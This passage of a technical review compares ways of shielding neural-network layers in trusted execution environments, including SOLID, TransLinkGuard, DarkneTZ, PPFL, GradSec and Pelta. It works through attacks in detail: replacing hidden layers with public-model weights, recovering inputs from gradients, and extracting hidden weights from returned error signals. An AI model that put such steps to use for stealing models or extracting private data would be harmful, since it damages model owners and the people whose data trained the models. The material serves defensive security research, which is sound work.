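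In Llama2-7B, the score was 11.11 with the first layer hidden and 11.19 with the whole model hidden, so SOLID stopped after one layer. With the second-to-last layer hidden, the score was only 3.06. A model that assigned equal probability to all of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens would have a loss of $\ln 32{,}000$, or about 10.4, so hiding the first layer makes the untrained copy slightly worse than guessing.

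The score predicted the results of the full attack well in the four models from 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. Its correlation with the average recovery ratio was between −0.92 and −0.98, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. In OPT-350M, the correlation was only −0.33. Hiding one group of its layers gave a score of 9.32, but the recovery ratio was still 91.5%.

Distillation difficulty measures how badly the exposed part of the model works before repair. Ren and colleagues' experiments with protected filters showed that this can be misleading. It works here because the score and the attack both fill the missing layers with random numbers. As a result, a layer that is available in a public model can still get a very high score, which TensorShield's score is meant to prevent.

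### Why the image-model benchmark found something different

In the benchmark of image classifiers, shielding the early layers protected the model no better than shielding the final ones. The attacks differ in several ways, and the most important difference is probably how the attacker replaces the shielded layers.

| | SOLID's tests | Image-model benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights in the hidden layers | Random | From the public ancestor |
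| Starting weights in the fully shielded baseline | Random | From the public ancestor |
| Examples available to the attacker | 51,000–500,000 | Fewer than 500 for CIFAR-100 |
| Result with early layers hidden | About the same as the baseline | 4.03 times the baseline |
| Result with the last layer hidden | 3.2–4.0 times the baseline | 3.92 times the baseline |

An image classifier's first four layers usually change little in fine-tuning, so the public layers that Li and colleagues use in *TEESlice* are good substitutes from the start. SOLID's attacker had to relearn an entire layer from scratch and failed despite having over a hundred times as many examples. This suggests that the starting weights matter a lot, although the networks and tasks also differed.

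SOLID's setting is realistic for a company that trains its own foundation model and never releases any version of it. An attacker would have no earlier public version to copy from. They might still adapt the early layers of an unrelated public model, but these would be much poorer substitutes.

### A fine-tuned model with a public base

Suppose a hospital supplier fine-tunes the public Llama2-7B on its own medical records and shields the first of the model's 32 layers. No published experiment seems to have tested this placement on a language model against an attacker known to replace the shielded layer with the same layer from the public model, so what follows is inferred from related results.

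The attacker copies layers 2 to 32 from the device and takes layer 1 from the public model. Whether the copy works depends on how far fine-tuning moved that layer. In *Game of Arrows*, Wang and colleagues found that the columns of a fine-tuned weight matrix typically pointed about 2 degrees away from the public ones. If two columns have the same length and an angle $\theta$ between them, replacing one with the other causes an error of

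$$2\sin(\theta/2)$$

relative to that length. For 2 degrees, the error is about 3.5%. A random column is usually at close to 90 degrees to the original, which gives an error of about 141%. The public layer would therefore be some 40 times closer to the hidden layer than SOLID's random replacement.

An error of 3.5% could still grow in later layers, but some evidence suggests it wouldn't ruin the model. Zhao and colleagues swapped a fifth of the layers between an original and a fine-tuned language model, and its MMLU score barely changed. The attacker's copy of the medical model would probably work well before they sent any queries. A few hundred examples could then correct part of the remaining error.

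Shielding layer 1 would also hide very little of the private training. If fine-tuning had changed all 32 layers equally, layer 1 would contain about 3% of the squared change in the decoder weights. Harada and colleagues found larger changes nearer the output, which would make layer 1's share even smaller. Shielding the last layer would hide more of the change, but an attacker could replace that layer with the ancestor's in the same way and then retrain it. For a model like this, shielding either end is unlikely to stop theft, and the choice between them matters much less than SOLID's results suggest.

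The early layers could be more valuable in a model adapted to a language that its base model barely covered, although the large changes in the Tibetan model were in its token table rather than in its first decoder layers.

A direct test would be easy to run because two of the SOLID team's victim models, Llama2-7B-chat and Llama2-70B-chat, are fine-tuned versions of public base models. Somebody could repeat the attack with the missing layers taken from those base models instead of filled with random numbers, and use the unmodified base models as the baselines.

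### A test on fine-tuned transformers

Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) made the closest existing comparison in *TransLinkGuard*, which proposes protecting language models by shuffling their weights. As baselines for their scheme, they hid either the first transformer layer, which they call Serdab, or the last transformer layer and everything after it, which they call DarkneTZ. They tested attacks on RoBERTa, BART, GPT-2, ChatGLM-6B and LLaMA2-7B, each fine-tuned for four tasks. The attacker trained all the weights on labelled examples amounting to less than 1% of the training data.

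With nothing hidden, the copy was on average 2.50 times as accurate as the black-box baseline. Hiding the first layer reduced this to 1.81 times, and hiding the last part reduced it to 1.73 times. Each option was better in 10 of the 20 cases.

| Model and task | Nothing hidden | First layer hidden | Last part hidden | Black-box baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics (GSM8K) | 42.7% | 15.9% | 3.2% | 1.0% |
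| LLaMA2-7B, medical questions | 71.0% | 13.5% | 17.0% | 0.0% |
| LLaMA2-7B, reading (SQuAD) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 26.3% | 4.5% |
| ChatGLM-6B, mathematics (GSM8K) | 34.9% | 12.8% | 28.2% | 3.9% |
| ChatGLM-6B, medical questions | 69.5% | 14.0% | 7.0% | 1.0% |
| ChatGLM-6B, reading (SQuAD) | 76.0% | 43.3% | 16.3% | 7.8% |

The better end to shield depended on both the model and the task. On mathematics, hiding the last part worked better for LLaMA2-7B, but hiding the first layer worked better for ChatGLM-6B. On SQuAD, hiding the last part worked better for all five models. These results don't support a general rule that the input end of a language model is safer.

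They don't settle the question of public ancestors, however, because the paper doesn't give the attacker's initial weights for the hidden layers. The low baselines suggest that the black-box attacker, at least, did not use a public model. In the SOLID tests, the public Llama2-7B-chat scored 20.2% on GSM8K before any attack. The black-box copy in the TransLinkGuard tests scored 1.0%, and even the copy with only its first layer missing scored 15.9%. On this task, an attacker might have done better by downloading the public chat model than by copying the victim.

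The LLaMA2-7B results also conflict with SOLID's finding that an attacker's copy can do little more than guess when the first layer is hidden. The attacker in the LLaMA2-7B test had far fewer examples than SOLID's but recovered about two-thirds of the victim's accuracy on SQuAD. That attacker may have had a better starting point, or examples of the right task may have helped more than SOLID's general ones.

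### Training data and prompts

SOLID is a defence against copying and does little for the other two aims. Huang and colleagues tested Llama2-7B with a membership attack that uses the model's answers. The attack scored 72.3 with SCARA, 72.2 with SAP-DP and 58.0 with the strongest defence they considered, where 50 is guessing. They note that SOLID adds no noise to the answers, so attacks that need only answers still work.

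Hiding one or two early layers also gives a user's prompt little protection from the host of a remote machine if the host knows the model's weights. In *Hidden No More*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) recovered prompts from hidden states with nearly perfect accuracy. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) reports that an attack on Qwen3-8B recovered 98–99% of tokens at layer 1 and 83–84% at layer 10.

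## Choosing layers to shield during on-device and federated training

The placements discussed so far protect a model that has finished training. Some devices also train the model on their owners' data, which gives an attacker gradients as well as weights and activations. Designers shield early layers against image reconstruction, final layers against membership inference, and a changing set of layers against attacks that collect gradients over many rounds. PPFL protects best against gradient leakage because it keeps every layer in the TEE while its weights are being updated. The evidence for shielding only one or two chosen layers is much weaker.

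### What training adds to the attacker's view

In federated learning, many devices train one model without sending their data to a server. The server sends the current global model to a group of devices, called clients. Each client trains it on local data and returns the new weights, or the change in them. The server averages the results into a new global model and starts another round. Google trains word prediction for its phone keyboard this way.

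Two parties are well placed to attack. The server's operator receives each client's update, unless a TEE or cryptography hides it. A client receives the global model in every round, and its owner, or malware on the device, can also read everything in ordinary memory during local training.

Ait Messaoud and colleagues built GradSec to protect the client side and assume that something else protects the server. They describe two ways to get the gradient of an exposed layer. One is to compare its weights before and after a training step:

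$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} = \frac{w_{\text{before}} - w_{\text{after}}}{\eta}$$

The other is to follow the backward pass, in which the device computes gradients from the last layer to the first. The gradient of layer $l$ is the product of the activation entering the layer and an error signal $\delta_l$, the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output before the non-linear function is applied. To hide a layer's gradient, GradSec therefore has to keep the layer's weights, input, output and error signal in the TEE.

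### How a gradient reveals an input

Take a single layer, $y = Wx + b$, and one training example $x$. Increasing the weight $W_{ij}$ slightly changes output $y_i$ by $x_j$ times as much. Increasing the bias $b_i$ changes $y_i$ by the same amount. The gradients are therefore

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial y_i}\,x_j, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b_i} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial y_i}$$

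and dividing the first by the second gives $x_j$. Suppose an output's three weight gradients are −0.08, −0.36 and −0.20, and its bias gradient is −0.4. The input was $(0.2, 0.9, 0.5)$. An attacker who has only the weights before and after the step can divide the weight changes by the bias change, and doesn't need to know $\eta$ because it cancels.

When a batch contains several examples, the gradients are averages over those examples, so the division gives a mixture of the inputs. If two photographs have output derivatives of 0.3 and 0.1, the attacker gets a blend of the two, with the first weighted three-quarters and the second one-quarter.

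If the layer is deeper in the network, the division gives the activation entering it, and the attacker still has to turn that activation back into an image. The division doesn't work on a convolution, because each weight's gradient is a sum over every position in the image. For networks with convolutions, attackers usually search for an input $x'$ and label $y'$ whose gradients match the observed ones, $g$:

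$$\arg\min_{x',\,y'}\; \mathrm{Dist}\!\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x',y')}{\partial w},\, g\right) + \alpha R(x')$$

Here $\mathrm{Dist}$ measures how far apart two sets of gradients are, and $R$ penalises unnatural images, as it does in the attacks on activations.

Du, Hu and colleagues surveyed and tested these attacks in *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning* (2024) and concluded that they pose a limited threat in practice. Reconstruction becomes much harder as a client takes more training steps before sending its update. A client with $N$ examples that makes $E$ passes through them in batches of $B$ takes $EN/B$ steps. In the main PPFL experiments, each client had 500 images and made 10 passes in batches of 16, or about 312 steps. Du and colleagues also found that the attacks worked only early in training and missed the details that carried the most private information.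 Simple processing of the gradients, such as rounding them, stopped the attacks.

These findings mostly concern a curious server, which receives only the total change after all the steps. Malware on the client can read the gradients after every step, so local training gives much less protection against it.

### Which layers' gradients leak most

Researchers disagree about which gradients reveal the most about the input. Ait Messaoud and colleagues found that hiding the early convolutional layers, especially the second, did most to prevent image reconstruction. In *Quantifying and Localizing Usable Information Leakage from Neural Network Gradients* (2021), Mo, Borovykh and colleagues estimated how likely an attacker was to recover the input or a private attribute, such as gender, from each layer's gradients. Fully connected layers usually leaked the most of both. They had developed similar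 measures for private attributes in *Layer-wise Characterization of Latent Information Leakage in Federated Learning* (2020).

The one-layer calculation may explain why fully connected layers leak so much, since an attacker can recover the activation that entered such a layer from its gradients. How easily that activation can be inverted depends on the layers before it. Gradient matching uses all the exposed layers, so the layer most useful to that attack may not be the one that leaks most by itself. A designer who relies on the rule that early layers reveal the input could therefore leave a revealing fully connected layer exposed.

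### Comparing successive global models

A client can learn about other people's data by subtracting one global model from the next. Let $\Delta_k$ be the update from client $k$, and suppose that the server averages $K$ of them. If client 1 took part, it can also remove its own contribution:

$$\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k \neq 1}\Delta_k = \frac{K\,(w_{t+1}-w_t) - \Delta_1}{K-1}$$

With two clients, this is the other client's exact update, and with ten, it is the average of the other nine clients' updates. Secure averaging on the server doesn't prevent this, because ordinary federated learning has to send every client the new model.

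Averaging protects individual images better than it protects general properties of the data. Mo and colleagues found that combining updates from different clients reduced leakage considerably, but more local passes through the data made little difference. The finding about local passes seems to conflict with Du and colleagues' result on local steps, but the two teams measured leakage differently, and Mo and colleagues included attributes as well as images.

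Property inference uses the information that remains in model updates after averaging. The attacker computes gradients on their own examples, some with a property such as a particular gender and some without, and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. They then apply the classifier to the differences between global models. Ait Messaoud and colleagues ran this attack on LeNet-5, a small image classifier, trained on photographs of faces, and reached an AUC of 0.99. The AUC is the chance that an attack scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

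### Passing errors out of the TEE in DarkneTZ

DarkneTZ can fine-tune a network as well as run it. During training, the trusted application has to send an error signal back out of the TEE so the ordinary application can update the exposed layers.

Mo and colleagues report that training only the last layer in the TEE added almost nothing to processor time, and filling the secure memory with layers added about 10%. To shield a layer that has no weights during training, such as one that shrinks feature maps, DarkneTZ also has to move the preceding convolution into the TEE, so the smallest practical shield can be larger for training than for inference.

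Membership inference attacks worked about equally well during fine-tuning and inference, and in both cases did no better than chance when the last layer was hidden. The doubts about DarkneTZ's inference results also apply here because the attack was the same.

The returning error signal creates a further weakness, which those tests didn't cover. Take the ResNet18 with ten classes and a shielded final layer $W$. If $p$ is the list of predicted probabilities and $y$ has a 1 for the labelled class and zeros elsewhere, the standard classification loss sends back

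$$e = W^{\top}(p - y)$$

An attacker who controls the device can submit the same photograph repeatedly, with a different label each time. The network's probabilities for the photograph stay the same, so subtracting the error for class 2 from the error for class 1 gives $w_2 - w_1$, the exact difference between two rows of the hidden matrix. Ten training steps give all the differences, which, together with ten biases, determine the class the network chooses. Recovering the same layer from labels alone took about 92,000 queries.

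The calculation assumes batches of one image and hidden weights that hardly change between steps. The attacker could keep the weights nearly constant by restarting from the original model each time. Freezing the exposed layers would prevent this attack, because no error signal would then have to leave the TEE.

### Training every layer inside the TEE with PPFL

Mo, Haddadi and colleagues (2021), in *PPFL*, argue that shielding a few layers is not enough in federated learning, where clients see the model at many stages of training. Their system shields all of them, one at a time:

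1. The server sets the starting weights of the first layer inside its own TEE and sends the layer, encrypted, to clients whose TEEs have room for it.
2. Each client attaches a small temporary classifier, so that the layer has a task to learn, and trains both inside its TEE.
3. The clients return the encrypted layer, and the server averages the versions inside its TEE. They repeat this until the layer stops improving or reaches a set number of rounds.
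4. The server releases the finished layer into ordinary memory and freezes it. Training then moves to the next layer, which takes the finished layer's activations as its input.

The last layer can stay in the TEE permanently. Each earlier layer appears in ordinary memory only in its final form, so a client cannot subtract successive versions of it. Finished layers are frozen, so no error signal has to leave the TEE.

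The researchers attacked two networks trained on CIFAR-10, using ordinary federated learning and PPFL.

| Attack | AlexNet, ordinary | AlexNet, PPFL | VGG9, ordinary | VGG9, PPFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image reconstruction (mean squared error; higher is safer) | 0.017 | About 1.3 | 0.008 | About 1.3 |
| Property inference (AUC) | 0.930 | About 0.5 | 0.862 | About 0.5 |
| Membership inference (precision) | 87.4% | 50.6% | 76.5% | 50.7% |

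The first two results follow almost directly from the design, since both attacks need gradients and PPFL provides none. They are therefore more convincing than a result that depends on the attacker's skill. The membership result is less convincing because it relies on hiding the last layer from the same attack used in the DarkneTZ tests, and the released layers may still contain traces of the training set.

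To measure the effect on training, the team recorded the accuracy of ordinary federated learning after 150 rounds and counted the rounds PPFL needed to match it. Each client had images from all ten classes in the mixed-data tests and from only two in the others.

| Network | Clients' data | Accuracy to match | Rounds with PPFL | Data sent, relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Mixed | 98.93% | 56 | 0.38× |
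| LeNet | Two classes each | 97.06% | Not reached (best 95.99%) | – |
| AlexNet | Mixed | 68.50% | 97 | 0.63× |
| AlexNet | Two classes each | 49.49% | 79 | 0.53× |
| VGG9 | Mixed | 63.09% | 171 | 2.87× |
| VGG9 | Two classes each | 46.70% | 36 | 0.60× |

PPFL often needed fewer rounds because one or two trained layers and a classifier were enough to reach these fairly low targets. With 50 rounds for each layer and mixed data, it reached 74% accuracy on AlexNet and 74.6% on VGG9, compared with 83.3% and 85.1% for training on all the data in one place. For VGG9 with two classes per client, accuracy peaked at about 55% after the second layer, and training more layers lowered it to 38.4%.

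Training the whole network is also slow. Each new layer requires another forward pass through all the finished ones, so six layers need $1+2+\dots+6 = 21$ layer computations instead of the usual six. Training each layer in turn for one round took 3.8 times as long as an ordinary round for AlexNet and 7.6 times as long for VGG9. The paper's main overhead figures for PPFL, up to about 15% for processor time and 21% for energy, are much smaller because the baseline is also layer-by-layer training, but outside the TEE.

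Training two layers at a time reduced the number of rounds AlexNet needed from 0.65 to 0.18 times as many as ordinary training on mixed data, and the number VGG9 needed from 1.14 to 0.43 times as many. This requires enough secure memory for both layers and everything training stores alongside them.

PPFL can also start from a public network, freeze its early layers and train only the last fully connected ones in the TEE. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was then close to that of centralized training, and the TEE added no more than about 7% to processor time. The exposed layers contain nothing from the clients' data, an approach that also worked best in the benchmark of finished models. However, the timing test used smaller versions of VGG16's last layers so that they would fit in the TEE.

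PPFL protects clients from each other and from the server, but not from malware on their own devices. Once the first layer is trained, it runs in ordinary memory, so the photographs have to pass through ordinary memory too. PPFL also does little against model stealing, because every client ends up with all the layers except perhaps the last.

### Shielding separate layers with GradSec

GradSec trains all layers together and shields only some of them. Ait Messaoud and colleagues tested it mainly on a LeNet-5 with four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. With DarkneTZ, protecting layers 2 and 5 requires shielding layers 3 and 4 too.

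| Attack | Layers shielded | Success without a shield | Success with the shield | Extra training time | Secure memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image reconstruction | 2 | Clear image | Blurry image | 20% | 0.57 MB |
| Membership inference | 5 | AUC 0.95 | AUC 0.85 | 212% | 0.70 MB |
| Both of the above | 2 and 5 | – | No combined test | 235% | 1.27 MB |
| Property inference | 2 to 5 | AUC 0.99 | AUC 0.85 | 266% | 1.84 MB |
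| Property inference | Two layers, moving | AUC 0.99 | AUC 0.78 | 58% | Up to 1.69 MB |

Shielding only layers 2 and 5 used about 30% less secure memory than shielding layers 2 to 5, but reduced training time by only 8%. Most of the training time was spent allocating secure memory for layer 5, which has far more weights than the other layers and is shielded in both cases.

These shields gave limited protection. The membership attack still had an AUC of 0.85, meaning it ranked a training example above a new one 85% of the time. Shielding more of the final layers reduced the attack's success only slightly further. In AlexNet, shielding all three fully connected layers worked better, reducing the AUC from 0.79 to 0.59.

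Shielding only the first of those three layers looked even safer, with a lower figure of 0.56, but only because the attacker used just the two exposed fully connected layers. They could have reached 0.59 by using the convolutional layers instead.

Only one network supports the reconstruction result, because the attack failed to produce a clear image from AlexNet even without a shield. The result also assumes the attacker can read gradients but not the data that produced them. GradSec keeps training photographs in secure storage, but if it shields only layer 2, layer 1 runs in ordinary memory and takes the photograph as its input. Malware with full control of that memory could copy the photograph without attacking any gradients. To hide the photograph from such malware, the designer has to shield layer 1 as well.

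In all these security tests, the researchers simulated the TEE by deleting the shielded layers' gradients from the attacker's data. The attacker did not try to work out the missing weights from the exposed activations on either side, or to fill them in from a public model.

### Whether a moving window hides anything for long

To defend against property inference, GradSec shields two neighbouring layers and changes the pair between rounds. In the best version, it shields layers 1 and 2 in 20% of rounds, 2 and 3 in 10%, 3 and 4 in 60%, and 4 and 5 in 10%. Every layer is therefore exposed in at least 30% of rounds.

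| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of rounds in which the layer is exposed | 80% | 70% | 30% | 30% | 90% |

A moving window eventually exposes every layer. If the server picks each position independently, even layer 3 has a 97% chance of being exposed at least once in ten rounds. The attacker soon has a recent copy of the entire model, so the window offers no real protection against theft. It is also a poor defence against image reconstruction and membership inference, because these attacks need only one round and the attacker can wait for one that exposes layer 2 or layer 5.

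The reported fall in property inference AUC from 0.99 to 0.78 probably reflects a weakness in the attack more than protection from the moving window. A fixed shield over layers 3 and 4 left the AUC at 0.99, and the moving window covers exactly those layers in 60% of rounds. An attacker who kept only those rounds would have the same kind of data as in the fixed test, though less of it. Gaps in the gradients could still make property inference harder in principle, because it uses many rounds.

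The attacker in the GradSec tests instead combined all the rounds and filled each gap with an average value. This may have confused the classifier, which would explain why hiding two moving layers appeared to work better than hiding four fixed ones. The researchers also chose the window probabilities against which this attack did worst, but a different attack might do best against those same probabilities.

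The attacker can use subtraction to recover part of what the window hides. Suppose a weight in layer 3 is 0.50 when the layer is exposed, changes during two hidden rounds, and is 0.56 when the layer is next exposed. The attacker doesn't know how much the weight changed in each round, but knows the total change was 0.06. A property that appeared in a single round would be harder to spot in the total, but one present throughout could still show clearly.

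### What stronger gradient attacks would change

PPFL and GradSec date from 2021 and 2022, so their tests don't cover attacks from 2025 and 2026. GradSec's reconstruction test used an attack from 2019. By 2024, according to Du and colleagues, newer attacks could reconstruct larger batches and more detailed images, and some searched only among the images that a trained generator could produce. There is no evidence that shielding layer 2 stops these newer attacks.

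A better attack could need fewer exposed layers, which would make shielding only one or two layers less useful. It would make much less difference to PPFL, which hides each layer throughout its training, because a better way to match gradients doesn't help an attacker who has no gradients.

A designer may not need to shield any layers from a curious server. Du and colleagues' results suggest that taking many local training steps and rounding the gradients already defeat most reconstruction attacks from 2024 or earlier. Some attacks get around these defenses by having the server alter the model so that each neuron responds to only one example in a batch. These changes are large enough for clients to detect if they check the model.

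### Shielding the first layers against adversarial examples

*Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments* (Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber, 2023) describes Pelta, a system that shields early layers for a different purpose. Pelta is meant to stop a client from using its copy of the model to make adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to cause a wrong answer. The client could otherwise use them against other people's copies, for instance by putting stickers on road signs.

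The usual attacks compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input image and change each pixel in the direction that increases the loss. By the chain rule, this gradient is a product of terms from every layer, computed from the last layer back to the first. Pelta hides the end of this calculation, from the first exposed layer back to the pixels. Hiding only a middle layer wouldn't work, because training still passes the correct error signal to the exposed layers before it, and the attacker can continue the calculation from there.

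The shield needs only about 15 MB for ViT-L/16 and 65 KB for BiT-M-R101x3. ViT-L/16 is a large vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. BiT-M-R101x3 is a convolutional network. The next table shows the share of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that each network still classified correctly after an attack. All 1,000 had been classified correctly before the attack.

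| Network | Standard attack (PGD), no shield | Standard attack, Pelta | Strongest attack (APGD), no shield | Strongest attack, Pelta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 1.2% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 90.6% |
| ResNet-56 | 0.0% | 81.3% | 0.0% | 57.1% |
| BiT-M-R101x3 | 0.0% | 74.1% | 0.0% | 57.3% |

The attacker replaced the hidden part of the calculation with a randomly initialised operation that upscaled the error signal to the size of the image. This worked better on the convolutional networks, where positions in the signal still roughly correspond to positions in the image.

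A random substitute is a weak test, for the same reason as in the SOLID experiments. Queyrut and colleagues leave to future work attacks that use the first layers of a public model or train a replacement. Using a public model's layers would be an obvious choice, because large vision transformers often start from public pretrained weights.

An attacker may also be able to solve for the shielded part of the vision transformer. This part multiplies each patch by a matrix and adds a fixed list of numbers for the patch's position, with no non-linear step. The next layer runs outside the TEE, so the result must be written to ordinary memory. With 224 × 224 images, each of the matrix's outputs depends on 768 weights and 196 position values, and every image gives 196 equations. Five suitable images would be enough to recover all these values, which would give the attacker the exact gradient that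 Pelta is meant to hide. Shielding a non-linear layer as well would make this harder but use more secure memory.

Pelta doesn't stop attacks that only query the model and observe its answers, as its designers acknowledge. It also doesn't check what a client sends back to the server. *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy via Stateful Proofs* (2024) points out that under PPFL, GradSec and Pelta, a client can still corrupt the global model by training on false data or submitting a false update.
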